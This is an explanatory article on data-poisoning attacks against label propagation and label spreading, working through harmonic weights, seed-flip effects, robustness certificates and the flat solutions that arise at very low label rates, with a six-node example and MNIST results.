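# Adversarial Attacks on Label Propagation and Label Spreading

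## What are label propagation and label spreading, and what can an attacker change?

Label propagation and label spreading are algorithms for semi-supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that uses a few labelled data points to predict the labels of many unlabelled ones. Both treat the data points as nodes of a graph, with edges that record how similar two points are, and average the known labels over the graph until every node has a value. With two classes, the sign of the value is the predicted label. In *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2022) call these the two established algorithms of the graph-based family. They list image classification, the discovery of drug interactions and social media mining among the uses of semi-supervised learning.

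The labels are few because they take a lot of work to produce. In speech recognition, for example, an accurate phonetic transcript can take 400 times as long to make as the recording takes to play (Zhu, 2005, *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs*), while unlabelled recordings take almost no effort to collect. In a crowdsourcing project, the people who supply the labels may be strangers with an interest in the result. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the algorithm's input that aims to spoil its output. Since all the predictions depend on a handful of labels, one or two well-chosen changes can sometimes spoil a large share of the predictions.

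(The community-detection algorithm that is also called label propagation, which has no labelled points to start from, is a different method.)

### The similarity graph

Write x_i for the features of data point i, such as the pixel values of an image. A seed is a data point that comes with a label, its seed label y_i, which is +1 or −1 in the two-class case. The label rate is the fraction of all nodes that are seeds. The usual weight for the edge between points i and j is the Gaussian kernel:

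W_ij = exp(−γ ‖x_i − x_j‖²)

Two identical points get weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast it falls. Some papers use a width σ instead, with γ = 1/(2σ²), so a large γ means a narrow kernel. At γ = 1, a neighbour at distance 1 has weight 0.37 and one at distance 2 has weight 0.018, about twenty times less. At γ = 0.1, the same two neighbours have weights 0.90 and 0.67, so the algorithm barely distinguishes them. When the kernel is extremely narrow, the nearest neighbour's label dominates each prediction, as *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) points out.

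The kernel joins every pair of points, but many users prefer a sparse graph that joins each point only to its k nearest neighbours. Zhu, who called graph design "more of an art than science", observed that sparse graphs did better in practice than fully connected ones. He guessed that this was because they leave out spurious links between dissimilar points.

The graph lets a label spread between very different points through a chain of similar ones. Two handwritten 2s may differ greatly pixel by pixel, yet be connected by a series of intermediate 2s, each close to the next. In one of Zhu's synthetic datasets, 2 seeds and 184 unlabelled points form two intertwined spirals. Label propagation recovers both spirals, while a rule that copies the label of the nearest seed does not. A false label on a seed would spread along its whole spiral in the same way.

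The example graph has six nodes, so readers can follow the calculations by hand. Seeds a, b and c have labels +1, −1 and +1, and nodes u1, u2 and u3 are unlabelled. The numbers on the edges are weights.

```
a (+1) ---2--- u1 ---1--- u2 ---1--- u3 ---1--- b (-1)
                                      |
                                      1
                                      |
                                    c (+1)
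```

A node's degree is the sum of its edge weights. Here the degrees are 2 for a, 1 each for b and c, 3 each for u1 and u3, and 2 for u2. The matrix D holds the degrees on its diagonal. Half the nodes in this example are seeds, a far higher label rate than in practice.

### Label propagation

Zhu and Ghahramani introduced the algorithm in a 2002 technical report, *Learning from Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Label Propagation*. In the form that Zhu's thesis gives it, it has three steps:

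1. Replace the value at every node by the weighted average of its neighbours' values.
2. Put the seeds back to their given labels.
3. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The second step is hard clamping. Without it the labels would fade into the general average, and Zhu wanted the seeds to act as persistent sources. On the six-node graph, with the unlabelled nodes starting at 0, the rounds go like this:

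| Round | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 7/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Limit | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The contributions of seeds b and c to u3 cancel, so u3 stays at 0 until the label of a has propagated across three edges to reach it. In the limit, u1 is (2·1 + 1/2)/3 = 5/6, u2 is (5/6 + 1/6)/2 = 1/2, and u3 is (1/2 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/6. All three predictions are +1, and the margin (the distance from the decision threshold, here 0) shrinks from 5/6 at u1 to 1/6 at u3.

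Zhu shows that the iteration converges to the same unique solution whatever the starting values, as long as every connected part of the graph contains at least one seed. This is called the harmonic solution. A harmonic function is one whose value at each interior point is the average of the values around it. *Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) calls the same method Laplace learning, after the equation that harmonic functions satisfy.

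A second route to the same answer starts from a cost. Zhu and colleagues define the energy of an assignment of values f as

E(f) = ½ Σ W_ij (f_i − f_j)² = f'Lf

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes, the prime marks a transpose, and L = D − W is the graph Laplacian. Each edge contributes its weight times the squared difference across it, so strongly linked nodes pay heavily for disagreeing. Label propagation fixes f at the seeds and chooses the remaining values to make E as small as possible. To see why this gives averages, take the derivative of E with respect to one unlabelled value f_i and set it to zero. The result is Σ_j W_ij (f_i − f_j) = 0, which rearranges to f_i = (Σ_j W_ij f_j)/d_i, the weighted average of the neighbours. On the example graph the harmonic solution has energy 7/3. Setting all three unlabelled nodes to +1 leaves only the edge u3–b in disagreement, but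 that edge alone costs 2² = 4.

The problem is easy to solve because labels can take fractional values, so the minimum is unique and can be found by solving a linear system. If every node had to take a whole label, finding an assignment that minimizes the objective for more than two classes would be NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known.

That system is the third description of label propagation, and the one that matters most for attacks. Sort the nodes into seeds (l) and unlabelled nodes (u), and cut the matrices into blocks to match: W_uu holds the weights among unlabelled nodes and W_ul the weights from unlabelled nodes to seeds. The averaging condition then reads (D_uu − W_uu) f = W_ul y, with f now standing for the unlabelled values only, and so

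f = (D_uu − W_uu)⁻¹ W_ul y = Ky

For the example, D_uu − W_uu has the rows (3, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 3). Inverting it and multiplying by W_ul gives K:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 10/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| u2 | 6/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 |
| u3 | 2/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Multiplying K by y = (+1, −1, +1) gives 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. K is the influence matrix, and its entries are harmonic weights. These weights are never negative and each row sums to 1, so every prediction is a weighted average of the seed labels. Zhu and colleagues also interpret them as probabilities. For example, a walker who starts at u2 and picks each next edge in proportion to the edge's weight has a 6/12 chance of reaching a before any other seed.

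The matrix K does not depend on the labels. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006) note in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* that, in a more general version of the method, the graph alone determines how labels propagate. This makes computation convenient for ordinary users, and it also lets an attacker who has the graph use K to calculate the effect of any change to the labels before making it.

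Some papers code the classes as 0 and 1 and assign labels with a threshold of 1/2, which shifts and rescales the values but doesn't change any prediction. Zhu and colleagues warn that a plain threshold tends to give badly unbalanced classes on real data. Their remedy, class mass normalisation, rescales the scores so that the class totals match the expected proportions. Bengio and colleagues estimate those proportions from the seed labels. In that case, a false seed label would do harm both through K and through the estimated proportions.

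### Label spreading

Hard clamping makes sense only if the seed labels are right. Zhu and colleagues assume noise-free labels. When labels are doubtful, they suggest moving each one to an extra node attached to its seed, so that the seed itself can take another value. This is soft clamping, which pulls a seed's output towards its label without fixing it there.

Label spreading has soft clamping built in. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, first rescale the weights by the degrees:

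S = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), so that S_ij = W_ij / √(d_i d_j)

The division damps the edges of nodes with large degrees. Y holds the seed labels and has 0 for every unlabelled node. (Zhou and colleagues give Y one column per class, but with two classes a single column of +1, −1 and 0 leads to the same decisions.) The algorithm then repeats

F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y

until it converges to

F = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹ Y

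where I is the identity matrix and α is a number strictly between 0 and 1. In each round a node takes a share α of its new value from its neighbours and a share 1 − α from its own starting value. Writing the inverse as a series, F = (1 − α)(Y + αSY + α²S²Y + …), shows what α does over distance: a label that has crossed k edges carries a discount of α^k. A small α keeps labels close to home and seeds close to their given values. An α near 1 lets labels travel far and leaves each seed only a weak tie to its own label.

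Label spreading also minimises an energy, which Zhou and colleagues define as the sum of two penalties. The first is on differences between neighbouring values, after each value is divided by the square root of its node's degree. The second, with weight μ, is on departures from Y. In their experiments they fixed α, which equals 1/(1 + μ), at 0.99, so μ was about 0.01. The second penalty also covers the unlabelled nodes, for which Y is 0, so label spreading, unlike label propagation, draws unlabelled values towards zero.

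The six-node graph shows how much the choice of α matters:

| | a | b | c | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given label | +1 | −1 | +1 | none | none | none |
| F at α = 0.5 | 0.61 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| F at α = 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Only the signs can be compared with the harmonic solution, because the factor 1 − α and the pull towards zero shrink all the values. All three unlabelled nodes come out as +1, as before. At α = 0.99, seed b also comes out positive, because its neighbours outweigh its own label. Bengio and colleagues consider it useful to let seed labels change when labels are noisy or classes overlap. A false label can still do harm, because it feeds into the values of other nodes even where the seed's own output ends up correct.

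Notation varies across the original papers. Here W always means the edge weights and S the normalised matrix. Some attack papers use S for the weights, Bengio and colleagues write L for the normalised matrix when they state label spreading, and in Zhu's thesis α is the kernel width.

### What the attacker can alter, and when

*A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) describes itself as the first systematic study of such attacks. It mostly concerns label propagation, and it treats what an attacker changes separately from the attacker's goal and knowledge and from how much the attacker can change.

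The simplest attack is label poisoning, which changes seed labels and leaves the graph unchanged. If the attacker adds a vector δ to the seed labels y, the harmonic solution changes from Ky to Ky + Kδ. To flip the label of seed i, the attacker sets δ_i = −2y_i. Franci and colleagues chose this kind of attack partly because the attacker only needs a way to get a wrong label recorded, not access to the training algorithm.

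Changing features is less direct. The Gaussian kernel computes weights from distances, so moving a data point changes its weights and therefore K. Liu and colleagues sketch an example with a cluster of unlabelled points next to one positive seed. The attacker can turn the cluster negative by flipping that seed's label, or by changing seed features to move the positive seed away from the cluster and negative seeds closer. Liu and colleagues' framework lets the attacker perturb either the seeds' labels or their features, but not both at once.

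An attacker may be able to add or delete edges without changing any features, but only when the graph is part of the data, as with citations between papers or links between accounts. In Liu and colleagues' setting, the learner builds the graph from the features, so edges change only when the features do.

The attacker may want a wrong label at one chosen node, or as many wrong labels as possible anywhere. Most work on label propagation studies the second aim. Liu and colleagues maximise the error rate for classification, or the root-mean-square error for regression (predicting a number instead of a class), and note that a small change to the objective would steer the output towards a labelling of the attacker's choice. Franci and colleagues also count errors wherever they occur. The margins suggest how different the two aims can be, since a shift of just over 1/6 in the right direction changes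 the prediction at u3, while u1 needs a shift of more than 5/6.

Studies differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. In the most generous case, the attacker has all the data and knows the algorithm, its settings, and the true labels of the unlabelled points. The last assumption is strong, since the victim (the party running the learner) needs the learner because those labels are missing. Liu and colleagues therefore include a version in which the attacker runs label propagation on the clean data and treats its predictions as the true labels. They also consider an attacker who doesn't know the victim's exact settings. In Franci and colleagues' study, the attacker sees the features and the seed labels but doesn't know which graph-based algorithm the victim will use.

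The problem only makes sense if the attacker is limited. Otherwise, an attacker on label propagation could flip every seed label, which would reverse every prediction because K(−y) = −Ky. For classification, the natural limit is a flip budget, the largest number of seed labels the attacker may change. For regression, labels are numbers that can move by any amount, so Liu and colleagues cap the Euclidean length of δ instead.

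All of these are poisoning attacks, because the attacker makes the change before the learner runs. A test-time attack, also called an evasion attack, leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input submitted to it. The distinction is clear for most classifiers but less so for label propagation, which has no trained model in the usual sense. The unlabelled points are already nodes in the graph, and they help determine each other's values. An attacker who alters an unlabelled point's features before the run is therefore poisoning the data, even if they care only about that point's predicted label.

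A test-time attack in the strict sense becomes possible once the victim uses the output to classify points outside the graph. Bengio and colleagues give a formula that assigns a new point the kernel-weighted average of the values already computed. An attacker who controls only the new point can change the weights but not the values. Franci and colleagues study a victim who instead trains an ordinary supervised classifier on the seed labels and the inferred ones. A poisoned seed label then affects the classifier's training both directly and through the labels inferred from it, and can change predictions on data that did not exist at the time of the attack.

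## Why can one seed label decide many predictions?

In label propagation, the prediction at node i is a weighted vote, the sum of K_ij y_j over all seeds j. A false label does little harm if its seed has a small share of the vote at every node, but the method doesn't keep the shares small or even.

### Harmonic weights as a random walk

Follow the random walker from an unlabelled node i to the first seed it meets, and write h_ij for the chance that this seed is j. The first step leads to a neighbour k with probability W_ik / d_i, and the chance of stopping at j from there is h_kj, so

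h_ij = Σ_k (W_ik / d_i) h_kj

with a value of 1 at seed j itself and 0 at every other seed. This is the averaging condition of the harmonic solution, for a set of labels in which seed j has 1 and the other seeds have 0. Multiplying K by those labels gives column j of K. Since the harmonic solution is unique, column j and the chances h_ij must be the same numbers.

The entries of K are therefore probabilities, so none is negative. Each row sums to 1 because the walk is certain to end. Doyle and Snell (2000), in *Random walks and electric networks*, prove that a walk along a street must end, and the proof carries over to any graph in which every node has a path to a seed. The chance that the walk never ends is a harmonic function of its starting node, with value 0 at every seed. A harmonic function takes its largest and smallest values at the seeds, so this one is 0 everywhere.

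The same work gives a formula that shows what makes a harmonic weight large. Let Q hold the one-step probabilities between unlabelled nodes and R those from unlabelled nodes to seeds. Then

K = (I − Q)⁻¹ R

and the entry of (I − Q)⁻¹ for nodes i and k is the expected number of visits to k, for a walk that starts at i, before the walk ends. In the six-node graph, a walk from u2 makes on average 0.75 visits to u1, 1.5 to u2 (counting the start) and 0.75 to u3. From u1 the next step leads to a with probability 2/3, which gives a a weight of 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2 at u2. From u3 the next step leads to b with probability 1/3 and to c with the same probability, so each of them gets 1/4. A seed has a large weight at a node if walks from that node often pass the seed's neighbours, and if a large part of those neighbours' edge weight leads to the seed.

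The prediction f_i is the expected value of the label (+1 or −1) at the seed where the walker stops. Calder and colleagues use this description to explain where label propagation fails.

### The same weights as voltages

We can treat the graph as a circuit in which each edge is a resistor whose conductance (1 divided by its resistance) equals the edge weight, and each seed is held at a voltage equal to its label. The current flowing into an unlabelled node must equal the current flowing out, so Σ_j W_ij (f_j − f_i) = 0. This is the averaging condition again, so the voltages at the unlabelled nodes are the predictions. The entry K_ij is the voltage at node i when seed j is at 1 volt and all other seeds are at 0.

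This makes column a of the example easy to work out by hand. Here a is at 1 volt, and b and c are at 0. The edge from a to u1 has weight 2, so its resistance is 1/2, and the next two edges have resistance 1 each. The edges from u3 to b and c both end at 0 volts, so they act in parallel, with a joint resistance of 1/2. The total resistance is 3. Voltage falls in proportion to resistance along the path, so it is 5/6 at u1, 1/2 at u2 and 1/6 at u3.

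No predicted value can lie outside the range of the seed labels. If an unlabelled node had the highest value in the graph, all its neighbours would need that value too, since its value is their average. The same would hold for their neighbours, and so on until the chain reached a seed. In regression this limits the damage, because labels between 0 and 1 can only give predictions between 0 and 1. It gives no such protection in classification, where the attacker only needs to move a value across 0.

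Each row of K sums to 1, so a seed can gain weight at a node only if other seeds lose weight there. The columns have no fixed total, so one seed can have a large weight at many nodes at once. Suppose someone attaches 1,000 unlabelled nodes to u1, each by a single edge. No current flows into a dead end, so each new node has the same voltage as u1, and the voltages at the old nodes don't change. Seed a then has 10/12 of the vote at u1 and at all 1,000 new nodes.

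### What one flip does

Flipping seed j changes the payoff at that seed from y_j to −y_j and leaves the walk as it was. The prediction at node i therefore changes by

−2 K_ij y_j

so the node moves by twice the seed's harmonic weight, away from the seed's original label. The prediction reverses exactly when the seed's label agreed with it and 2K_ij is larger than the margin |f_i|. On the example graph, the three possible flips give these values:

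| Labels | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10/12 | 6/12 | 2/12 |
| a flipped | −10/12 | −6/12 | −2/12 |
| b flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c flipped | 8/12 | 0 | −8/12 |

Flipping seed a's label reverses all three predictions. Flipping b reverses none, because b was the only negative seed and flipping it makes every seed positive. Flipping c reverses u3 and puts u2 exactly on the threshold, where the prediction depends on how the software breaks ties. Seeds b and c have identical columns in K, so their flips have different effects only because their labels differ.

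A seed with more than half the weight at a node decides that node's prediction, whatever the other seeds' labels are. Seed a has 10/12 of the weight at u1 and exactly half at u2. But a seed can be decisive with far less. At u3, seed a has only 2/12 of the weight, less than either b or c. Because b and c cancel each other out, the margin is only 2/12, and flipping a's label changes the value by 4/12, enough to reverse the prediction. With the 1,000 extra nodes attached to u1, the same flip would reverse 1,003 predictions.

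### Column sums and the largest singular value

The sum of column j measures seed j's total influence, because flipping the seed changes the sum of all predictions by twice that amount. In the example, the column sums are 1.5 for a and 0.75 each for b and c. Column sums always add up to the number of unlabelled nodes, since each row sums to 1, so their average is the number of unlabelled nodes divided by the number of seeds. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Calder and colleagues used a label rate of 0.23%, at which the average column sum is more than 430. On any graph with this label rate, at least one seed must have that much influence, however evenly influence is spread among the seeds.

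Research on social networks arrived at the same quantity. A stubborn agent is a person or automated account whose opinion never changes, so it corresponds to a seed. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) models a network whose other members gradually adjust their opinions to the posts they see. The expected opinions settle at values that satisfy the averaging condition, with posting rates in place of edge weights. Those values depend only on the network and the stubborn agents, even if people become less responsive over time at different speeds. Earlier work defined a node's harmonic influence centrality as how far the node could shift the average opinion by switching its own. For a seed in label propagation, this is proportional to its column sum. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) expresses this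 centrality in terms of the voltages in the equivalent circuit.

An attacker on regression can change several labels at once by arbitrary amounts. The largest singular value of K measures how far such an attack can move the predictions. It is the largest possible ratio of the Euclidean length of the change in the predictions, Kδ, to that of the label change, δ. Liu and colleagues use it for an attacker who treats the clean predictions as the truth and wants to move them as far as possible. For a label change of a given length, this attacker does best by choosing δ along the right singular vector that belongs to the largest singular value, in either direction. In the example, the singular value is 1.08 and the vector is about (0.88, 0.34, 0.34), so the attacker changes the label of a the most and those of b and c by smaller, equal amounts.

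The column sums limit how large or small this singular value can be. Shifting every label by the same amount shifts every prediction by that amount, so the singular value is at least the square root of the average column sum. It can't exceed the square root of the largest column sum, because the square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares. In the example, the limits are 1 and 1.22. At a label rate of 0.23%, the lower limit is about 21, so some small label changes produce a prediction change at least about 21 times as long. Much of that factor is due to there being more predictions than labels. A singular value well above the lower limit indicates that the graph concentrates influence.

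Neither number is a count of reversed predictions. Both are calculated without the margins and would be the same for any set of seed labels, even though flipping b in the example is harmless and flipping c is not.

### The smallest attack on one node

For a single target node, the attacker can find the smallest successful set of flips exactly, with nothing more than a sort. Call a seed agreeing if its label matches the current prediction at the target. Flipping any other seed widens the margin, so the smallest attack never includes one. Flipping a set F of agreeing seeds lowers the margin at node i to

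|f_i| − 2 Σ_{j in F} K_ij

Each seed's contribution stays the same whatever else the attacker flips, so for any number of flips, the best choice is the agreeing seeds with the largest harmonic weights. The attacker flips these seeds in descending order of weight until their weights sum to more than |f_i|/2.

If this takes r flips, no smaller set can reverse the prediction, so r is also an exact robustness certificate. The prediction withstands every attack of up to r − 1 flips, apart from possible ties, and an attack of r flips can reverse it.

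With the labels as given, flipping seed a's label alone reverses all three predictions. A reversal requires flipping more than 5/12 of the weight at u1, 3/12 at u2 and 1/12 at u3, and a's weight exceeds the threshold at each node. If b's label were also +1, all three predictions would be +1 with a margin of 1, and an attacker would need to flip more than 6/12 of the weight at each node. Seed a would still have enough weight at u1. At u2, flipping a would change exactly 6/12 of the weight and produce a tie, so a reversal would take two flips. At u3, the largest seed weight is 5/12, so a reversal would also take two flips.

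The number of flips a node can withstand depends on both its margin and how the weight is spread across seeds, so a prediction that looks confident can depend on a single label. To change the prediction for a node with a margin of 0.6, an attacker must flip seeds that together hold more than 0.3 of the weight. This takes at least 16 flips if no seed holds more than 0.02, but only one if a seed that agrees with the prediction holds 0.35.

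The certificate is still useful when the labels are already poisoned. If the attacker flipped at most k labels, undoing the attack also takes at most k flips, so a prediction that no set of up to k flips can change would be the same under the clean labels. The prediction may still be wrong, since label propagation also makes mistakes on clean data.

The calculation needs only one row of K, which can be found by solving one linear system. A simulation can also estimate the row. Doyle and Snell calculate that 10,000 walks from a node give about a 95% chance of estimating a hitting probability to within 0.01. That may be accurate enough for an attacker, but a certificate needs the exact weights or a proven bound on the error.

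With more than two classes, the attacker compares the predicted class with one rival at a time. Relabelling a seed from the predicted class to the rival closes the gap between their scores by twice the seed's weight, and relabelling a seed from any third class to the rival closes it by the seed's weight. Sorting the seeds by these amounts gives the exact minimum number of relabelled seeds for each rival, and the attacker takes the smallest of these. This method depends on a fixed decision rule. Under class mass normalisation, the cut-off for each node depends on the total of all the predictions and possibly on the seed labels too, so the count no longer applies.

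### Why the ordering fails for many nodes

Each node has its own ordering of the seeds. In the example, the agreeing seed with the most weight is a at u1 and c at u3. An attacker who wants to reverse many predictions with one set of flips has to combine these orderings, and the obvious method to try is sorting the seeds by column sum.

Choosing the positive seeds with the largest column sums lowers the average prediction the most, because the contributions add up over both nodes and seeds. The same choice may not reverse the most predictions, because a shift that stops just short of the threshold reverses nothing, and one that goes far past it achieves no more than one that barely crosses. Hunter and Zaman also treat the average opinion and the number of people above a threshold as separate objectives. They prove that the average has diminishing returns as a stubborn agent gains more people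 to influence, so a simple step-by-step choice of targets can come close to the best result.

A small case shows how far apart the two aims can be. Take four seeds, all with label +1, and 14 unlabelled nodes that have edges only to the seeds, so that the harmonic weights are simply each node's edge weights divided by its degree:

| | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 10 nodes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
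| Each of 4 nodes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Column sum | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The flip budget is 2, and a prediction reverses when the flipped seeds have more than half the weight at that node. Seed s has the largest column sum and is the only seed whose flip reverses any predictions alone. Flipping s with any other seed reverses only 4 predictions, because such a pair has only 0.4 of the weight in the group of ten. Flipping p and q together reverses 10 predictions, but flipping either one alone reverses none, so ranking seeds individually doesn't reveal this pair. Liu and colleagues class the general problem of choosing which seeds to flip as NP-hard.

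For each of the 14 nodes, an attacker can reverse the prediction by flipping some pair of labels, so single-node certificates protect none of them at a budget of 2. But no pair reverses more than 10 predictions, so at least 4 always survive. This guarantee is called a collective certificate because it accounts for the attacker having to use one set of flips against all nodes. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) derives both single-node and collective certificates for certain neural networks, where the predictions are not a fixed linear function of the labels and even the single-node problem is hard.

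### Graphs that concentrate weight

Weight is most concentrated behind a bridge, an edge whose removal would split the graph in two. If one side of the bridge contains no seeds, any walk that starts there must cross the bridge before it can stop, so every node on that side has the same row of K as the node at the bridge's far end. If that far-end node is a seed, it has a weight of 1 across the entire region. A bridge of weight 0.001 transmits the prediction as fully as one of weight 1, because the walk cannot stop without crossing it. The margins on both sides of the bridge are also equal, so they do not reveal that the whole region depends on one weak link.

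A tight cluster with a single seed behaves in almost the same way. If the edges inside the cluster are strong, its unlabelled nodes all have nearly the same value, so they can be treated roughly as one node. Let g be the total weight of the edges from these nodes to the cluster's seed, and h the total weight of the edges that leave the cluster. The seed's harmonic weight is then at least about g/(g + h), which is more than half whenever g is larger than h. The number of nodes in the cluster affects this estimate only through these totals. The cluster in Liu and colleagues' example is of this type.

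The Gaussian kernel can create such clusters even though it joins every pair of points. Consider an unlabelled point with one seed at distance 1 and ten seeds at distance 2, and ignore all other points. At γ = 1 the near seed has 67% of the weight, more than the other ten combined. At γ = 0.1 it has 12%. Zhu and colleagues describe their method as a form of nearest-neighbour classification in which random walks determine what counts as near.

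A seed on the path between two regions has the opposite effect, because walks stop there. If u2 in the example had a label, seed a would have 2/3 of the weight at u1 and none at u3, where u2, b and c would each have 1/3. Flipping a's label could then change the prediction at u1 but not at any node beyond u2.

Seeds of high degree also attract weight, since they have many edges, or heavy ones, through which a walk can reach them. In the example, the degree of a is the weight of its only edge. Changing that weight has the following effect on column a:

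| Degree of a | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

However heavy the edge becomes, a never has more than 0.6 of the weight at u2 or 0.2 at u3, because the edges further along the path limit its influence. A seed's degree is therefore only a rough guide to its influence on this graph. Degree is a much better guide at very low label rates, where walks last so long that their starting point hardly matters. Calder and colleagues show that, at these rates, each seed's weight at almost every node approaches its share of the seeds' total degree.

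## Why can a few flips push almost every node into one class?

If each seed has the same harmonic weight at every unlabelled node, the rows of K are identical, so all these nodes get the same prediction. Label propagation approaches this state when seeds are very rare. Almost all nodes then have nearly the same value, so a small change to that value can move them across the threshold together.

### The value that nearly all nodes share

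A random walk on a connected graph gradually forgets where it started. In the long run, it spends a share of its steps at each node equal to that node's share of the total degree. The number of steps it needs to forget its start is the mixing time. When seeds are plentiful, the walk usually stops well before then. When they are very rare, it nearly always mixes first, and from that point the chance of stepping onto seed j is proportional to d_j, wherever the walk began. The chance that j is the first seed it meets is therefore about d_j divided by the total degree of the seeds. At almost every node the prediction is about

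m = Σ d_j y_j / Σ d_j

with both sums over the seeds. This is the degree-weighted label mean, which Calder and colleagues derive in this way. With labels of +1 and −1, its sign simply picks the class whose seeds have the larger total degree, as Calder and Drenska (2024), in *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian*, point out.

Walks in the six-node graph are short, and one from u2 takes 3 steps on average. Raising the weights of the edges u1–u2 and u2–u3 from 1 to 100 has much the same effect as making seeds rare, because the walk now goes back and forth between unlabelled nodes for about 100 steps before it stops. The predictions become:

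| Labels | m | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| a flipped | −0.5 | −0.51 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| b flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c flipped | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |

On the original graph, the predictions under the given labels ranged from 5/6 to 1/6. Here all three stay within 0.02 of m, whatever the labels. The sign of m decides every prediction unless m is so close to 0 that the small differences between nodes matter, as it is when c is flipped.

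Minimising the energy E(f) gives the same constant. Suppose all unlabelled nodes share one value and no two seeds are neighbours. Edges between unlabelled nodes then add nothing to the energy, and each seed adds its degree times the squared difference between its label and the shared value. The total is smallest when the shared value is m. A solution that changed gradually from one label to the other would have small differences across a huge number of edges, and when seeds are rare these add up to more energy than a few abrupt jumps. The solution is therefore flat, with a sharp spike at each seed. In an example from Calder and colleagues with 10,000 random points in a square, two of them labelled 0 and 1, most of the predicted values are very close to 0.5.

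Both derivations assume that a seed's neighbours are close to the common value. If they aren't, degree overstates the seed's influence. Suppose a seed's only edge, of weight 10, leads to a node whose only other edge has weight 1. The seed's degree is 10, but the two edges in series conduct like a single edge of weight 10/11, so m should use 10/11 instead of the degree.

### How the problem came to light

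Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) first described the flat solution in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*. They fixed the number of seeds and let the number of unlabelled points grow without limit. For data in two or more dimensions, they proved that a function can match every seed label, be constant almost everywhere else, and still have an energy arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof is short in three or more dimensions. Suppose the solution forms a cone around a seed, changing from the seed's label to the constant over a distance r. The squared slope is proportional to 1/r², and the volume of the cone's base is proportional to r^d, where d is the number of dimensions. The energy is therefore proportional to r^(d−2), which goes to zero as r shrinks. In two dimensions, the proof needs a logarithmic shape instead of a cone. On a line, the method gives sensible answers as long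 as the kernel narrows as points are added, because a random walk can't get past a seed without stopping. If the kernel keeps its width, the walk can jump over seeds, and Nadler and colleagues show that the solution then becomes flat on a line too.

They also tried an easy classification problem, with 3,000 points drawn from two round Gaussian clusters in the plane, one per class, and two labelled points in each. A line midway between the cluster centres would misclassify only about 2% of points. Label propagation with a threshold of 0 misclassified 45%, although a better-chosen threshold gave sensible results. Nadler and colleagues knew of no theoretical explanation for why a good threshold usually existed. The constant m explains it, because the small local differences vary around that level.

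In the same test, running the averaging iteration for 1,000 rounds instead of solving the linear system gave an error of 17.1%, even though the iteration had not yet converged. Because unlabelled nodes start at 0, their values after 1,000 rounds include only walks that reach a seed within 1,000 steps. This leaves out the longest walks, which contribute most to the flat part of the solution, so stopping early may have improved the predictions.

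*Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe, 2020) shows how rare seeds must be for this to happen on graphs that join random points within roughly ε of each other. Earlier proofs kept the number of seeds fixed, but its proof lets the number grow with the data. Under some conditions on ε, the solution becomes constant if the label rate β is far below ε², and follows the labels smoothly if β is far above ε².

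A rough calculation shows where ε² comes from. Each step of the walk covers about ε, and the walk takes about 1/β steps to meet a seed. A random walk of k steps typically ends about √k step lengths from its start, so this one ends about ε/√β away. The prediction is an average of nearby labels if that distance is small compared with the whole dataset, but if it is larger than the dataset, the walk has covered all of it and the starting point no longer matters. For example, with 10 seeds among 70,000 points, a walk takes about 7,000 steps, and its final distance from the start is about 84 times the distance between neighbours.

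Both analyses extend to soft clamping, so loosening the tie between a seed and its label does not by itself prevent the flat solution.

### What subtracting the mean does on MNIST

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes. In 2020, Calder and colleagues joined each image to its 10 nearest neighbours, using features from a neural network trained without labels, and drew the seeds at random 100 times. Label propagation reached about 95% accuracy with 16 labels per class but averaged 16% with one label per class, against 10% for guessing.

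With ten classes, each class has its own score and its own m, which is the class's share of the seeds' total degree. Most nodes get the label of the class with the largest share. With one seed per class, this is the class whose seed has the highest degree, which has little to do with what the images show.

Calder and colleagues then subtracted each class's constant from its scores before choosing the largest. This change alone raised accuracy from 16% to 85.9%. Information from the seeds' labels had reached the rest of the graph, but it was in small differences between nodes that the constant had obscured.

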